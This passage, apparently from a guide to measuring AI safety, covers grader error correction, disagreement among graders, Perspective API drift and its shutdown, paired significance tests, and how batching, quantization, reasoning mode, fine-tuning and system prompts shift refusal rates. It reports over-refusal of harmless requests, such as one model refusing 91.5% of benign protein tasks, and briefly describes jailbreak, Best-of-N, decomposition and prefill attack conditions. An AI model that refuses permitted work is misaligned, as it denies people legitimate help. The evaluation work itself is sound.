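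$$\text{A: } \frac{0.0728-0.02}{0.90+0.98-1} = \frac{0.0528}{0.88} = 0.06$$

$$\text{B: } \frac{0.0467-0.005}{0.70+0.995-1} = \frac{0.0417}{0.695} = 0.06$$

Both return the true 6%, so the fall from 7.3% to 4.7% disappears.

In practice the contractor has to estimate the error rates from a calibration set of answers that people have labelled. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) recommends reporting the corrected rate with a confidence interval, and gives a method for choosing a calibration set that narrows the interval.

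The correction helps little if the grader is barely better than guessing. *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* (2026) requires the grader to flag harmful answers more often than harmless ones. If it flags both equally often, the formula divides by zero. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) adds that the result becomes unstable as the divisor gets small. With a divisor of 0.1, a one-percentage-point error in the reported rate becomes a ten-point error in the corrected rate.

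A small calibration set can make the corrected rate wrong even when the grader is good. If the contractor runs Grader A on 200 answers that people have labeled harmless, the grader should wrongly flag about four, but about one time in twenty it will flag eight or more. With eight, the contractor would estimate the false-positive rate at 4% and get a corrected rate of 3.8% instead of 6%. When harmful answers are rare, the contractor therefore needs many harmless answers in the calibration set. If the reported rate is below the estimated false-positive rate, the corrected rate is negative, which makes it obvious that something is wrong.

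A more serious problem is that error rates measured on one model may not hold for the next. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* notes that reusing a calibration across models assumes the error rates stay the same. Suppose the practice switches to a model whose harmful answers are subtler, so that Grader A catches 60% of them instead of 90%. If 60 of 1,000 answers are harmful, the reported rate is 5.5%. The contractor's old correction would lower this to 4.0%, which is further from the true rate of 6% than the uncorrected figure.

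A reported rate of zero is also hard to interpret. In *Catching One in Five* (2026), a study of agents that carry out transactions, the grader caught only about a fifth of the failure patterns. The paper argues that a reported rate of 0% puts no limit on the true rate without independent human data. That's right, because the grader's sensitivity can only be measured against human labels. If those labels showed that the grader catches 20% of harmful answers, 1,000 answers without a flag would suggest a true rate below roughly 1.5%.

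The formula also assumes that both graders are meant to detect the same thing. If A flags any answer that goes along with a harmful request and B flags only answers containing usable instructions, there is no single true rate for both to estimate.

### How far safety graders disagree

Graders in real tests often disagree more than A and B do. Jeon, Medler and colleagues (2026), in *Do Encoders Suffice?*, ran seven safety graders on 563,216 pairs of prompts and answers from 16 models. They measured agreement with kappa, which is 0 when graders agree no more often than they would by chance and 1 when they always agree. Kappa across all seven graders was about 0.23, but only 0.095 for decomposition attacks, which split a harmful request into innocent-looking parts.

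Two of the seven graders, StrongReject and Claude Judge, used Claude Haiku 4.5, yet their agreement (kappa) was 0.033, the lowest that Jeon and colleagues report for any pair. SorryBench and AILuminate used models from different companies and reached 0.668. StrongReject produces a graded score, so the cut-off between harmful and safe may explain some of its disagreement with Claude Judge. Still, recording only the grader's model omits most of what determined the verdicts, so a record also needs the grader's instructions and threshold.

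Jeon and colleagues then kept only the answers that every grader called safe or at least five called harmful. Kappa rose to 0.805, but they had to discard 45% of the data. The rise is little evidence that the graders were right, because the researchers had selected answers on which the graders largely agreed.

A grader's verdicts depend on both the model and the wording of its instructions. *Are LLM Safety Judges Policy-Invariant?* (2026) found that pairs of models gave the same verdict on 63% to 88% of identical items. Rewriting the safety policy in the grader's instructions changed the verdict on 2.9% to 7.4% of items. Adding irrelevant details, such as version numbers and notes about a review committee, flipped 2.5% to 10.5% of verdicts, mostly from safe to unsafe. Teams should therefore put a grading policy's version number in the file name instead of the policy text.

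The style of an answer can also affect the grader. According to *A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026), Chen and Goldfarb-Tarrant reported in 2025 that starting an answer with an apology could shift graders' preferences by up to 98%. An update that makes the assistant more apologetic might therefore improve its safety score even if the assistant gives the same harmful advice.

*A Coin Flip for Safety* also compared four graders with 6,642 human labels on answers from four open models under several kinds of attack. On a subset with equal numbers of harmful and harmless answers, the graders often did little better than chance. HarmBench's classifier, for example, correctly judged about 45% of the answers that Llama-3.1-8B gave to plain harmful requests, and about 58% of those from a larger Gemma model.

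The sample makes the graders look worse than they would in ordinary use. To save effort, people labelled only answers that another grader, StrongReject, had already flagged as harmful. This left out the many plain refusals, which are easy to grade. It also means that the study can't show how many harmful answers StrongReject missed. What it does show is that a flag can be weak evidence during an attack. By the paper's counts, people judged only 1,437 of the 6,642 flagged answers harmful. (The paper attaches the percentages the wrong way round, but the size of its balanced subset fits the counts.)

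The Best-of-N attack makes up to 10,000 attempts at each request, which gives a grader many chances to flag a harmless answer by mistake. In one comparison, it had the highest success rate until the researchers multiplied each attack's rate by the share of its flags that were correct, after which it had the lowest. This adjustment corrects only for false alarms, while the Rogan–Gladen formula also accounts for harmful answers that the grader misses.

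A panel of graders doesn't necessarily solve the problem. *ShallowDefend* (2026) found only moderate correlation between graders' verdicts on individual answers, so it reports its results under several graders to show readers how much a result depends on the grader. But *A Coin Flip for Safety* found that its graders were nearly unanimous and consistently wrong on some kinds of request. A team can therefore use agreement between graders to help decide which answers people should read first, but not as a substitute for reading them.

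### A shared grader that changed and is now closing

Perspective API is a free service from Jigsaw, a Google subsidiary, that gives a text a toxicity score between 0 and 1. Jigsaw launched it in 2017 for moderating online comments, and researchers soon also used it to grade language models. Jigsaw retrained the model behind the service from time to time. Users couldn't ask for an earlier version, and Jigsaw told them it couldn't announce every update.

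*On the Challenges of Using Black-Box APIs for Toxicity Evaluation in Research* (Pozzobon, Ermis and colleagues, 2023) measured how much this affected published results. The study began with RealToxicityPrompts, a collection of about 100,000 sentences from the web. Its creators split each sentence into a prompt and a continuation, so that researchers could give a model the prompt and see whether its continuation was toxic. The creators scored the texts with Perspective before September 2020.

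In February 2023, Pozzobon and colleagues scored the same texts again. About 10,000 prompts had moved from toxic (a score above 0.5) to non-toxic, and 232 had moved the other way. They report that the number of toxic prompts fell by 49%, although their counts of 21,744 before and 11,676 after give 46%.

Many of the new scores look like improvements. The old version scored the sentence "Semen Padang Football Club is an Indonesian professional football club" at 0.87, and the new one scored it at 0.01. Scores seemed to rise most for prompts containing slurs. But even when a change improves the grader, new results can't be compared with old ones.

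HELM, a public benchmark that adds models over time, kept the toxicity scores that each model received when it joined, so its table mixed scores from different versions of Perspective. In April 2023, when HELM had been running for only about six months, Pozzobon and colleagues rescored the saved outputs of all 37 models. The share of toxic outputs changed for 13 of them, which led to 24 changes in rank. OpenAI's text-curie-001 went from 35th place to 23rd. The least toxic models mostly kept their places, so someone choosing from the top of the table would have noticed little.

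Research on reducing toxicity had a similar problem. The UDDIA paper compared its method's results with rivals' scores taken from an earlier paper. After rescoring, UDDIA's measured worst-case toxicity fell from 33.2% to 23.6%, but the method compared less well with its rivals than before. Rescoring only part of the data can also mislead. When Pozzobon and colleagues rescored the models' continuations but kept the old labels for the prompts, the models looked less toxic than when the researchers rescored both.

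*Bye Bye PERSPECTIVE API* (Hartmann, Tonneau and colleagues, 2026) surveys 241 papers that use or study Perspective. Of these, 61 used it to evaluate language models, 50 to measure online discussion and 29 to filter training data. Another 83 compared other systems with it, and 18 were critiques. The paper points out that using one classifier both to filter the training data and to grade the resulting model can hide the classifier's mistakes. For example, Perspective tends to flag African-American English too often, so a filter built on it removes too much of that dialect from the training data. Grading the model with Perspective then can't reveal what is missing.

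Jigsaw's *Sunset Announcement and Transition Period* gives 31 December 2026 as Perspective's last day and offers no direct help with migration. After that, nobody will be able to check an old Perspective score by running the text again. Hartmann and colleagues have therefore released scores for 5.9 million texts from 77 datasets. The release contains identifiers and scores but not the texts, which users must get from the original datasets, and some may no longer be available. It also doesn't cover new texts. Teams with their own archives of Perspective-scored model answers have until the end of the month to rescore them with the current version.

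Hartmann and colleagues also propose ten requirements for a successor:

| Requirement | What it asks for |
|---|---|
| Reproducibility | Record the model, dataset and metric, and give each version a fixed name |
| Validity | State what the tool measures and where it stops applying |
| Contextuality | Take account of the speaker, the target and the conversation |
| Uncertainty | Make the score reflect how far people agree |
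| Multilinguality | Test and report each language separately |
| Independence | Keep the tool open-source and separate from what it evaluates |
| Transparency | Let outsiders inspect the weights, training data and labelling rules |
| Legitimacy | Define toxicity with the communities it affects, and keep their disagreements visible |
| Accountability | Audit continuously and publish the findings and repairs |
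| Sustainability | Spread the funding so that one funder's departure doesn't end the service |

According to Hartmann and colleagues, no available classifier meets both of the first two requirements. Their paper doesn't test a successor, so the list is a proposal and may be too demanding in places. They acknowledge, for example, that collecting information about speakers and targets creates privacy risks. In the meantime, they advise new projects to use open-weight models with clear versions. A team that runs such a model on its own machines can keep using it indefinitely, because no provider can retrain it or shut it down. But the team has to maintain it, and an old classifier will increasingly miss new slang and new kinds of attack.

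### How to change a grader

Most teams will eventually need a new grader because the old one is being discontinued, costs too much or makes too many mistakes. To switch, they should save the old answers, score them with both graders and publish how the verdicts overlap.

The contractor first saves the full text of every prompt and answer, together with the old grader's verdicts. Pass rates alone aren't enough, because the new grader needs the answers themselves to score them. While the old grader still works, the contractor should also run it a second time on the same answers. If ten verdicts change between the two runs, a similar number of disagreements between the old and new graders may be noise.

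The contractor then runs both graders on the same answers. With Graders A and B and the 1,000 answers from earlier, the result might look like this:

| | B flags the answer | B passes the answer |
|---|---|---|
| **A flags the answer** | 45 | 28 |
| **A passes the answer** | 2 | 925 |

The table shows how many answers the graders disagreed about, which the two rates alone do not. If A and B had each flagged 28 answers that the other passed, their rates would be identical even though they disagreed about 56 answers.

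Next, someone reads the 30 disputed answers, ideally without knowing which grader flagged them. They should also read a random sample of the answers on which the graders agree, because both graders can be wrong. Suppose five of the 925 answers that both graders passed are harmful. A random sample of 100 would miss all five more often than not, so finding no harmful answers in the sample doesn't prove there are none.

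If the practice is changing its model at the same time, the contractor should score answers from both the old and the new model with both graders. Comparing the two models under the same grader shows how the assistant has changed, as measured by that grader. The effect of the new grader can be seen by comparing both graders' verdicts on the same answers. People should label some of the new model's answers too, since either grader may make different mistakes on them than on the old model's.

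The contractor can then report the result like this: "On the same 1,000 answers, Grader A marked 7.3% as harmful and Grader B marked 4.7%. They disagreed on 30 answers. Results from June onwards use Grader B." The contractor should include the table and the human labels. Any chart of results over time should show a break in June, unless the contractor rescores all the earlier answers with Grader B.

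If the old grader is no longer available, the contractor can still run the new one on the saved answers and compare its verdicts with the old ones. If nobody saved the answers, the old results can stay in the file, labelled with the old grader's name, but the contractor shouldn't compare them with results from the new grader.

For graders that a provider can change, the contractor also needs a control set. Pozzobon and colleagues recommend that benchmark maintainers keep a fixed set of texts and rescore it every time they add a model. If the control set's scores change, the maintainers should rescore all the earlier models, and mark or remove the results of any they can't rescore. The practice can likewise run its grader on a few hundred saved answers before each new test. If the verdicts differ from the earlier ones by more than the grader's usual variation, the contractor should find out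 why before attributing a change in test results to the assistant.

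## Measuring how far safety results move when a setting changes

With the grader fixed, the contractor can go back to the assistant's inventory and find out how much each row matters. The contractor first runs the safety test twice with nothing changed, to see how much the results vary by themselves. The contractor then changes one setting, runs the same prompts again, and checks whether the results move by more than that.

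The first step is to run the same test twice with the same settings, because a single run can mislead. Latif, Dailey and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluation and Restoration of Safety in Reasoning-Tuned LLMs*, compared a small reasoning model with a copy they had retrained to be safer. In one run, the retrained copy gave unsafe answers 3 points more often than the original. In another run of the same two models, with matching recorded settings, it gave them 5.5 points less often. Someone who saw only one run would have concluded that retraining made the model less safe or safer, depending on the run.

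### A paired test on 400 prompts

Suppose the contractor wants to know whether a friendlier system prompt weakens the assistant's refusals. The contractor sends 400 harmful prompts with the old system prompt, then sends them again with nothing changed. Nine answers go from safe to unsafe and eight go from unsafe to safe. The unsafe rate rises by only a quarter of a percentage point, although 17 verdicts change.

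Next comes a run with the new system prompt, which the contractor compares with the first run:

| | Safe with the new prompt | Unsafe with the new prompt |
|---|---|---|
| **Safe with the old prompt** | 348 | 22 |
| **Unsafe with the old prompt** | 6 | 24 |

The number of unsafe answers rose from 30 (7.5%) to 46 (11.5%), a net increase of 16 answers, or 4 percentage points.

The total of 28 changed verdicts is weak evidence, because 17 changed when the contractor did nothing. The direction of the changes is much better evidence. If the new system prompt had no effect, each changed verdict would be as likely to go one way as the other, like a coin toss, and 22 to 6 is a lopsided result for 28 tosses. McNemar's test measures how lopsided. With $b$ answers that became unsafe and $c$ that became safe, the statistic is

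$$\chi^2 = \frac{(b-c)^2}{b+c} = \frac{(22-6)^2}{28} = 9.14.$$

This gives a p-value of about 0.0025, which is the probability of a split at least this uneven if the setting made no difference. An exact calculation, which is safer with small counts, gives about 0.004. For the unchanged rerun, the statistic is $(9-8)^2/17 = 0.06$ and the p-value is about 0.8.

The 372 prompts with the same verdict both times don't enter the formula. Pairing the answers makes the test more sensitive. If the contractor had compared 30 out of 400 with 46 out of 400 as if they came from different sets of prompts, the p-value would have been about 0.05.

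A p-value doesn't give the size of the effect, so the contractor should also report a confidence interval. Here the 95% interval for the net change runs from about 1.4 to 6.6 points. The new system prompt probably makes the assistant worse, but the interval is too wide to tell whether by a little or a lot.

The provider might still change something between the two runs, which would look exactly like an effect of the new system prompt. The contractor can guard against this by sending each prompt under both settings within minutes of each other, or by switching back to the old setting at the end to see whether the old results return. Testing many settings also produces false alarms. With ten settings that do nothing and a threshold of 0.05, there is about a 40% chance that at least one will look significant. Dividing the threshold by the number of settings, to 0.005 here, is a crude but adequate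 remedy.

Changing one setting at a time can also miss the combined effects of several changes. A new system prompt and a higher temperature might each be harmless alone but do damage together. Once the contractor has chosen all the changes, the complete new configuration needs its own test run.

If the contractor collects several answers to each prompt, the prompt should still count once, because answers to the same prompt tend to agree. Five answers to each of 400 prompts are therefore not 2,000 independent observations. After their contradictory runs, Latif and colleagues collected eight answers per prompt, averaged the verdicts within each prompt, and calculated confidence intervals by resampling whole prompts.

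The test also needs harmless prompts, since an assistant can get a perfect refusal rate by refusing everything. *RefusalBench* (Weidener, Brkić and colleagues, 2026) has 47 protein-design tasks, each written in three versions: one about a harmless human protein, one about a borderline target, and one about a "dual-use" target such as a toxin, where legitimate research could also help someone cause harm. Kimi K2.6, a Chinese model, refused 95.3% of the dual-use requests and 91.5% of the harmless ones. xAI's Grok 4.20 refused 81.7% and 3.0%. Kimi has the higher refusal rate, but Grok is far better at telling the two kinds of request apart. Subtracting the harmless rate from the dual-use rate gives a score called Youden's J, which is 0.04 for Kimi and 0.79 for Grok.

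### Why an unchanged test gives different results

A language model writes one token at a time. For each position, it calculates a probability for every possible token, and the serving software picks one at random according to those probabilities. A higher temperature raises the chance of picking an unlikely token. The random seed is the number that starts the sequence of random choices.

*The Instability of Safety* tested four open models, each with 7 to 12 billion parameters, on 876 harmful prompts. Each model answered every prompt 20 times, using five seeds at each of four temperatures. On average, the 20 answers did not all receive the same verdict for 24.9% of prompts.

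That figure is less alarming than it sounds, because a prompt counts if just one answer in 20 differs from the others, and the grader could choose between refusal, partial compliance and full compliance. The figure fell to 11.4% when the study counted partial compliance as refusal, and was 17.8% when it counted partial compliance as compliance. These figures don't measure how far the overall refusal rate would move from one run to the next, which is usually much less because changes in opposite directions cancel out.

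Instability also varied widely by type of prompt. For Llama 3.1 8B, 89% of the copyright-related prompts were unstable, meaning that fewer than 16 of the 20 verdicts agreed, while none of the 15 self-harm prompts were. A team therefore has to estimate run-to-run variation by rerunning its own prompts rather than using an estimate from someone else's test.

The same prompt often gets different answers even at temperature 0, where the software always picks the most probable token and should in theory give the same answer every time. Qwen 2.5 7B gave five identical answers to only 17.6% of prompts, and Llama 3.1 8B did so for 73.4%. The grader's verdicts varied for 5% to 12% of prompts, depending on the model. Some of this variation came from the grader itself, which gave mixed verdicts on nine Qwen prompts for which all five answers were identical, perhaps because it was running at temperature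 1.

Most of the variation in the text probably comes from rounding. Computers keep a limited number of digits, so the order in which they add numbers can affect the total. For example, a machine that keeps three digits can get two different totals when it adds 100, 0.4 and 0.4. If it starts with 100 + 0.4, it rounds 100.4 to 100, and adding the second 0.4 gives 100 again. If it adds the small numbers first, it gets 100 + 0.8, which it rounds to 101.

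The order of addition can depend on other people's requests. To save money, a server processes many requests together in a batch, and the size of the batch affects how the chip splits up long sums. Thinking Machines Lab's *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* investigated why answers vary at temperature 0. Willison (2025), a software developer who writes about AI, quotes its main conclusion that the load on the server varies, and the batch size varies with it. The answer to the question about the dog's sedative could depend on how busy the provider was when the question was asked.

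*Same Probe, Different Numbers* (2026) cites research in which models' answers changed with the type and number of chips and the precision of the arithmetic, even though the software always picked the most probable token.

Rounding errors are tiny and usually don't change a model's answer. *Beyond Reproducibility* (2026) measured token probabilities on several chips and at several batch sizes, and found negligible variation for probabilities near 0 or 1 but significant variation between 0.2 and 0.8. If a model gives "Sorry" a probability of 0.41 as the first word of its answer and "Sure" 0.40, a small error can make "Sure" the more likely word, and the rest of the answer follows from it. Results are most likely to flip on prompts where the model is about equally likely to refuse or comply.

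Engineers can remove the effect of batch size with software that always adds numbers in the same order. In *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, 1,000 runs of one prompt at temperature 0 produced 80 different answers with ordinary software and one with the fixed-order version. According to LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025), the serving program SGLang now has a mode built on this work. But in one case described in *LLM-42* (2026), a single request that needed repeatable answers cut the whole server's output by 56%. The paper suggests that such slowdowns may be why companies mostly use these modes only for debugging. A team that runs its own model could switch the mode on for tests, but it would then be testing a slightly different configuration from the one its users get.

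Kadadekar (2026), in *A Paired Testing Protocol for Batch-Conditioned Refusal Robustness in LLM Serving*, measured how much batching alone affects safety by varying the batch conditions for three models of 1 to 3 billion parameters. The automated grader's verdict changed on 0.51% of safety items. A reviewer read 63 of the apparent changes and found that only 17 were real, which lowers the estimate to about 0.16%. Many of the others were refusals in different words. Kadadekar later reran 55 items whose verdicts had changed. The verdicts changed again on 22 of them with ordinary software and on none with the fixed-order software.

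Across 15 models, batching changed between 0% and 2.39% of verdicts, with about twice as many changes towards refusal as towards compliance. The effect was small in these tests, so batching is unlikely to explain a 4-point net change like the contractor's.

### Switching reasoning on

Qwen3, a family of open models from Alibaba, has a switch that makes the model write out its reasoning before it answers. The switch doesn't change the weights, so an experiment can isolate its effect. Latif and colleagues sent harmful requests to Qwen3 models of four sizes with the switch off and on, keeping the precision and the length limit constant within each size.

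| Size (billions of parameters) | Unsafe answers, reasoning off | Unsafe answers, reasoning on | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | 47.1% | 52.8% | +5.7 points |
| 1.7 | 31.7% | 40.8% | +9.1 points |
| 4 | 16.4% | 18.9% | +2.5 points |
| 8 | 18.3% | 20.0% | +1.7 points |

The differences were significant at the three smaller sizes by McNemar's test. At 8 billion parameters the p-value was 0.0535, just above the usual 0.05 threshold, so the paper's statement that more reasoning raised the unsafe rate "in all cases" slightly overstates the result for final answers. When the researchers also counted harmful material in the written-out reasoning, the unsafe rate rose by 5.2 to 13.4 points, and the increase was significant at every size. Which measure a company should use depends on whether its users can see the reasoning.

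The effect can also go the other way. In Kaplan's experiment, described earlier, switching reasoning on hid the damage that harmful medical training had done. A developer who changes this setting can't assume the result will be safer or less safe, and has to test with reasoning both on and off.

Reasoning can also lead to missing answers, for example if a model reaches its length limit before answering. In a separate test, VibeThinker-3B, a small reasoning model, gave a final answer to only 63.8% of the requests in one set, and 18.3% of those answers were unsafe. Counting the missing answers as safe would lower the unsafe rate to 11.7% without making the model any safer. The contractor should report missing answers separately.

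Latif and colleagues also compared two versions of OLMo 3, an open model whose developer publishes its training recipe. The reasoning version answered 7.6% of one set of requests unsafely, compared with 3.9% for the ordinary version. But the two versions also had different training data and objectives, so this comparison can't isolate the effect of reasoning.

### Running a model at lower precision

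People who run models on their own machines often use quantized copies, and so do some hosts. *Is 4-Bit Quantization More Than Noise to a Chat Model's Safety Behaviour?* (Kaya, 2026) compared three chat models of 3 to 4 billion parameters with 4-bit copies, in which each weight takes one of only 16 values. The control was an 8-bit copy, whose rounding is much finer. In one test, the 8-bit copies changed the verdict on 3% to 10% of prompts but left the overall rates about the same, which is roughly what one would expect from a change with no real effect.

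The 4-bit copy of Llama-3.2-3B complied with 34.8% of 400 jailbreaks (prompts written to trick a model into complying), compared with 45.0% for the original. Verdicts moved towards refusal on 54 prompts and towards compliance on 13, while the 8-bit copy showed no clear shift on the same prompts. The 4-bit copy also refused 5.7 percentage points more of the harmless requests written in the style of a jailbreak, so it was not better at recognising harm.

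Qwen2.5-3B moved in the opposite direction. When Kaya supplied the first few words of a compliant answer, the model's 4-bit copy gave harmful content for 24.2% of requests, compared with 18.0% for the original. The third model showed no significant shift in either test.

To find out why, Kaya made copies of the two affected models with random errors as large as the real rounding errors. The effects of the random errors averaged close to zero. Reversing the real errors, so that every weight moved the other way, also reversed the estimated direction of each shift. The behaviour therefore depends on the particular rounding errors in a copy. Another common 4-bit format, Q4_K_M, shifted neither model in the tests where the first format had. An inventory entry should name the exact file, because "4-bit" is too vague.

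Many developers check a quantized copy of a model by testing the quality of its answers. In *Quality Is Not a Safety Proxy Under Quantization*, Kadadekar (2026) looked at 51 combinations of model and format. In ten of them, quality held steady or improved while refusals of harmful requests fell by 11 to 68 points. Refusals fell most in a copy of Llama 3.2 1B made with a method called GPTQ. Its quality score rose by 8 points, so a developer who tested only quality would have missed the drop in refusals.

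Kadadekar and Kaya got conflicting results for the same model and method. Kadadekar's GPTQ copy of Llama 3.2 3B refused 21 points less often than the original, while Kaya's complied with jailbreaks 5 points less often. They used different prompts, graders and copies, any of which could explain the conflict. Neither result is a good guide to how another GPTQ copy would behave.

A steady refusal rate can also hide many changes in which prompts a model refuses. *Alignment Collapse Under KV Cache Quantization* (2026) left the weights alone and quantized the cache, which holds a model's working memory of the conversation. Of 320 harmful prompts, Mixtral 8x7B refused 120 before the change and 123 with the cache reduced to 4 bits. By calculation from the paper's percentages, it now complied with 19 prompts it had previously refused and refused 22 it had previously answered. McNemar's test would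 correctly find no significant difference, since the net change was only three refusals. But any of those 19 prompts could be the one that matters to a customer, so a team with a short list of requests that its assistant must never answer should check each one individually, several times.

### Training the same model twice

Fine-tuning means training a finished model further on one's own examples. In *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency*, Fraser, Dawkins and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned a Llama model with 1 billion parameters and a Mistral model with 7 billion on ordinary questions and answers that contained no harmful material. They saved 150 versions during training and sent each 440 harmful requests.

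Training on the two standard sets of questions and answers made the models comply with more harmful requests in every case, but the size of the increase depended partly on chance. In the most extreme case, the researchers trained the Llama model five times on the same data, changing only the random seed. One of the resulting models fulfilled 73% of the harmful requests and another 82%.

Fine-tuning a model twice on the same data can produce different results, and testing one of the resulting models repeatedly won't reveal that variation. Suppose a company fine-tunes a model once on its old customer emails and once on its new ones, and the second version does 5 points worse. The new emails may be the cause, but two training runs on the old emails might have differed by as much. To compare the two sets of emails, the company needs several training runs on each. It also needs to test the particular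 model it plans to release, because another model trained the same way may behave differently.

### From small models to large ones

The experiments on reasoning, quantization and fine-tuning mostly used models with fewer than 10 billion parameters. Outside researchers can download these models and run them cheaply, but they can't get the weights of the leading commercial models. It's unclear how far the results apply to the commercial models.

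These causes apply to large models generally, which run on the same kinds of chips, in batches, with the same rounding. But the number of verdicts that change depends on how many prompts are borderline for the model, and more thorough safety training might leave fewer of these. Commercial services may also have separate filters that stay in place when the model's precision changes. Both are reasons to expect smaller effects in commercial products, but they are guesses until someone measures them.

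The two larger Qwen3 models changed less than the two smaller ones, so the effect may be weaker in larger models. But it didn't shrink steadily with size, and four models from one family, the largest with 8 billion parameters, are weak evidence about a model many times larger. Small-model results are a good reason to test a commercial model, but they shouldn't be used in a risk assessment as an estimate of what that test would find.

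### Four system prompts

Customers of a commercial model can't usually change its precision or training, but they can change its system prompt. Weidener and colleagues tested how much this matters on 36 of the RefusalBench prompts, split equally among harmless, borderline and dual-use targets. They used four versions of the system prompt. The first was blank, the second told the model to act as a senior researcher and use professional judgment about risks, the third described the user as a credentialed scientist, and the fourth told the model to refuse when in doubt. Each model answered each prompt five times under each version.

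| Model | Lowest refusal rate | Highest refusal rate | Range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 94.4% | 100.0% | 5.6 points |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 80.6% | 87.2% | 6.7 points |
| DeepSeek R1 | 4.4% | 31.1% | 26.7 points |
| Mistral Large 3 | 0.0% | 35.6% | 35.6 points |
| Amazon Nova Pro | 0.0% | 86.7% | 86.7 points |

The three models that aren't from Anthropic refused most often when instructed to refuse if in doubt. Nova Pro refused nothing under the other three versions, so almost all of its caution on these prompts came from that one instruction, which any customer could delete.

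The two Claude models look very stable partly because of the choice of prompts. Both refused every borderline and dual-use request under every version, so only their results on the harmless third of the prompts could vary. Sonnet's refusal rate on that third ranged from 41.7% to 61.7%, a 20-point difference that shrinks to 6.7 points across all the prompts. Oddly, Sonnet refused harmless requests most often when the system prompt vouched for the user.

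Most of the Claude refusals came back as content-filter responses from Anthropic's service. Weidener and colleagues take this as a sign that there is a filter in front of the model and that the system prompt has little effect on it. That seems plausible, and if so, the test measured the filter and the model together. A customer who used the same model without that filter might get quite different results.

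A faulty grader nearly reversed one of the findings. One of the three grading models labelled 58% of its assigned answers as non-responses, though many were long technical replies. The study's original definition counted non-responses as refusals, so DeepSeek R1 would have appeared to refuse 93.3% of requests with no system prompt and only 77.2% when told to refuse. The researchers excluded non-responses from their count of refusals for this test and disclosed the change. The corrected rates were 15.0% with no system prompt and 31.1% when told to refuse.

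The published confidence intervals are also probably too narrow, because they treat 180 answers as independent although the answers came from 36 prompts. All the prompts concern protein design, and the five models have successors. The ranges show that a system prompt can have a very large effect on one model and a much smaller effect on another. They don't measure the effect of the practice's own system prompt, which covers sedatives and opening hours.

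### The developer interface and the chat product

Most researchers test a model through its API, the interface developers use to call it from their own programs. But most of the public uses a chat website or app, where the company adds its own system prompt, moderation and tools, so a safety result from one may not hold for the other.

Encarnación, Behzad and colleagues (2026), in *What Current AI Benchmarks Leave Unmeasured*, compared OpenAI's GPT-5.3 Instant on the ChatGPT website and through the API. They used 401 multiple-choice questions from BBQ, a test of social bias, and SafetyBench, a test of safety knowledge. On both the website and the API, they asked each question three times with web search on and three times with it off. They collected all 4,812 answers within one week to limit the chance that the model would change.

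The differences in accuracy between the API and the website were small, and neither was always more accurate. On SafetyBench without search, the API got 88.5% right and the website 85.9%. With search on, the API fell to 80.6% and the website to 84.4%.

Because the researchers repeated every question, they could also compare the difference between the two routes with the ordinary variation within each. On SafetyBench without search, two API answers to the same question disagreed 4.3% of the time, two website answers 8.2% of the time, and an API answer and a website answer 10.3% of the time. In all four comparisons, answers disagreed a little more often between routes than within either one. Someone who had asked each question once by each route would have seen only the 10.3% and might have attributed all of the disagreement to the route.

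This design compares two complete products, so it can help decide where to run a safety test, but it can't explain the gap or show which part to fix. The website and the API differ in several settings at once, and outsiders can't switch the website's system prompt or moderation on and off separately.

It also provides little evidence about refusals. The model refused only six times, across four questions, and it refused three of those questions in only one of three runs. Encarnación and colleagues argue that a guardrail is useless if people can get past it by asking again. The argument is reasonable, but six refusals of multiple-choice questions about social bias are too few to show how ChatGPT handles dangerous requests.

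A paired test can also help when people disagree about whether a result from one route applies to another. Suppose a charity tests a chatbot through its API and finds that it often gives voters the wrong polling hours. The company objects that its website has safeguards that the API lacks. The charity can send the same questions by both routes on the same days, repeating each one several times. It can then count how many questions the chatbot gets wrong more often on the API and how many it gets wrong more often on the website.

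If the API's error rate is much higher than the website's, the company is right that its website does better, although the test won't show that the safeguards are the reason. If the two rates are about the same, the missing safeguards probably explain little of the API's error rate. Either way, the API result matters to anyone building a voter-information service on it, because the website's safeguards wouldn't protect that service's users.

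## Checking that a provider still serves the model that was tested

A paired test describes a system on the days it is tested. To rely on March's refusal rate in June, the practice needs some evidence that the provider is still serving the same system.

The simplest precaution is to pin a snapshot instead of using an alias, which can move to a newer model. On a developer's own service, this normally fixes the weights but not the filters and routing around them. On another company's servers, even a version number in the model's name may not fix the weights. In January 2026, Together AI redirected requests for Mistral-7B-Instruct-v0.3 to a different model, Ministral-3-14B-Instruct-2512. Together AI listed the switch in its public changelog, but a customer who had pinned the old name and didn't read the changelog would have started getting another model's answers without knowing it. Chauvin,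 Lalanne and colleagues detected the switch from the answers alone, using a method described below (*Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs*, 2026).

### OpenAI's fingerprint field

OpenAI attaches a short string called `system_fingerprint` to some of its responses. It says the string identifies the backend configuration that handled the request, and advises developers to treat a new value as a sign that something has changed. Ristea and Mavroudis tested whether a safety claim could rely on this string. Between 11 March and 10 May 2026, they sent one fixed prompt to six model names in blocks of 100 requests, always with temperature 0, the same seed and the same account. They collected 69,600 values, 11,600 for each name.

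| Model name | Share of the commonest value | Distinct values |
|---|---|---|
| gpt-4o-2024-05-13 | 18.8% | 37 |
| gpt-4o-2024-11-20 | 14.8% | 77 |
| gpt-4o-2024-08-06 | 10.2% | 129 |
| gpt-4o (alias) | 10.4% | 137 |
| gpt-4.1-2025-04-14 | 8.4% | 163 |
| gpt-4.1 (alias) | 7.2% | 223 |

Even the most stable snapshot returned 37 different values in two months. A customer who followed OpenAI's advice literally would have had an alarm almost every time they checked.

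The values are more useful for identifying which snapshot an alias points to. The alias gpt-4o shared 121 values with the August 2024 snapshot, which is 94% of the snapshot's values and 88% of the alias's. It shared none with the other two GPT-4o snapshots. This fits OpenAI's documentation, which listed the alias as pointing to the August snapshot at the time. The alias gpt-4.1 shared 156 values with its April 2025 snapshot, which is 96% of the snapshot's values but only 70% of the alias's. The alias's other 67 values may belong to servers that happened not to handle any of the snapshot requests, or the alias may sometimes have reached something other than that snapshot, and the field doesn't show which.

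A new value doesn't prove that the model behaves differently. The string covers the serving software and hardware as well as the model, though OpenAI hasn't published exactly what goes into it. A large provider could run the same weights on dozens of combinations of chip and software version, each with its own value. Ristea and Mavroudis counted the values but didn't report whether the answers also differed.

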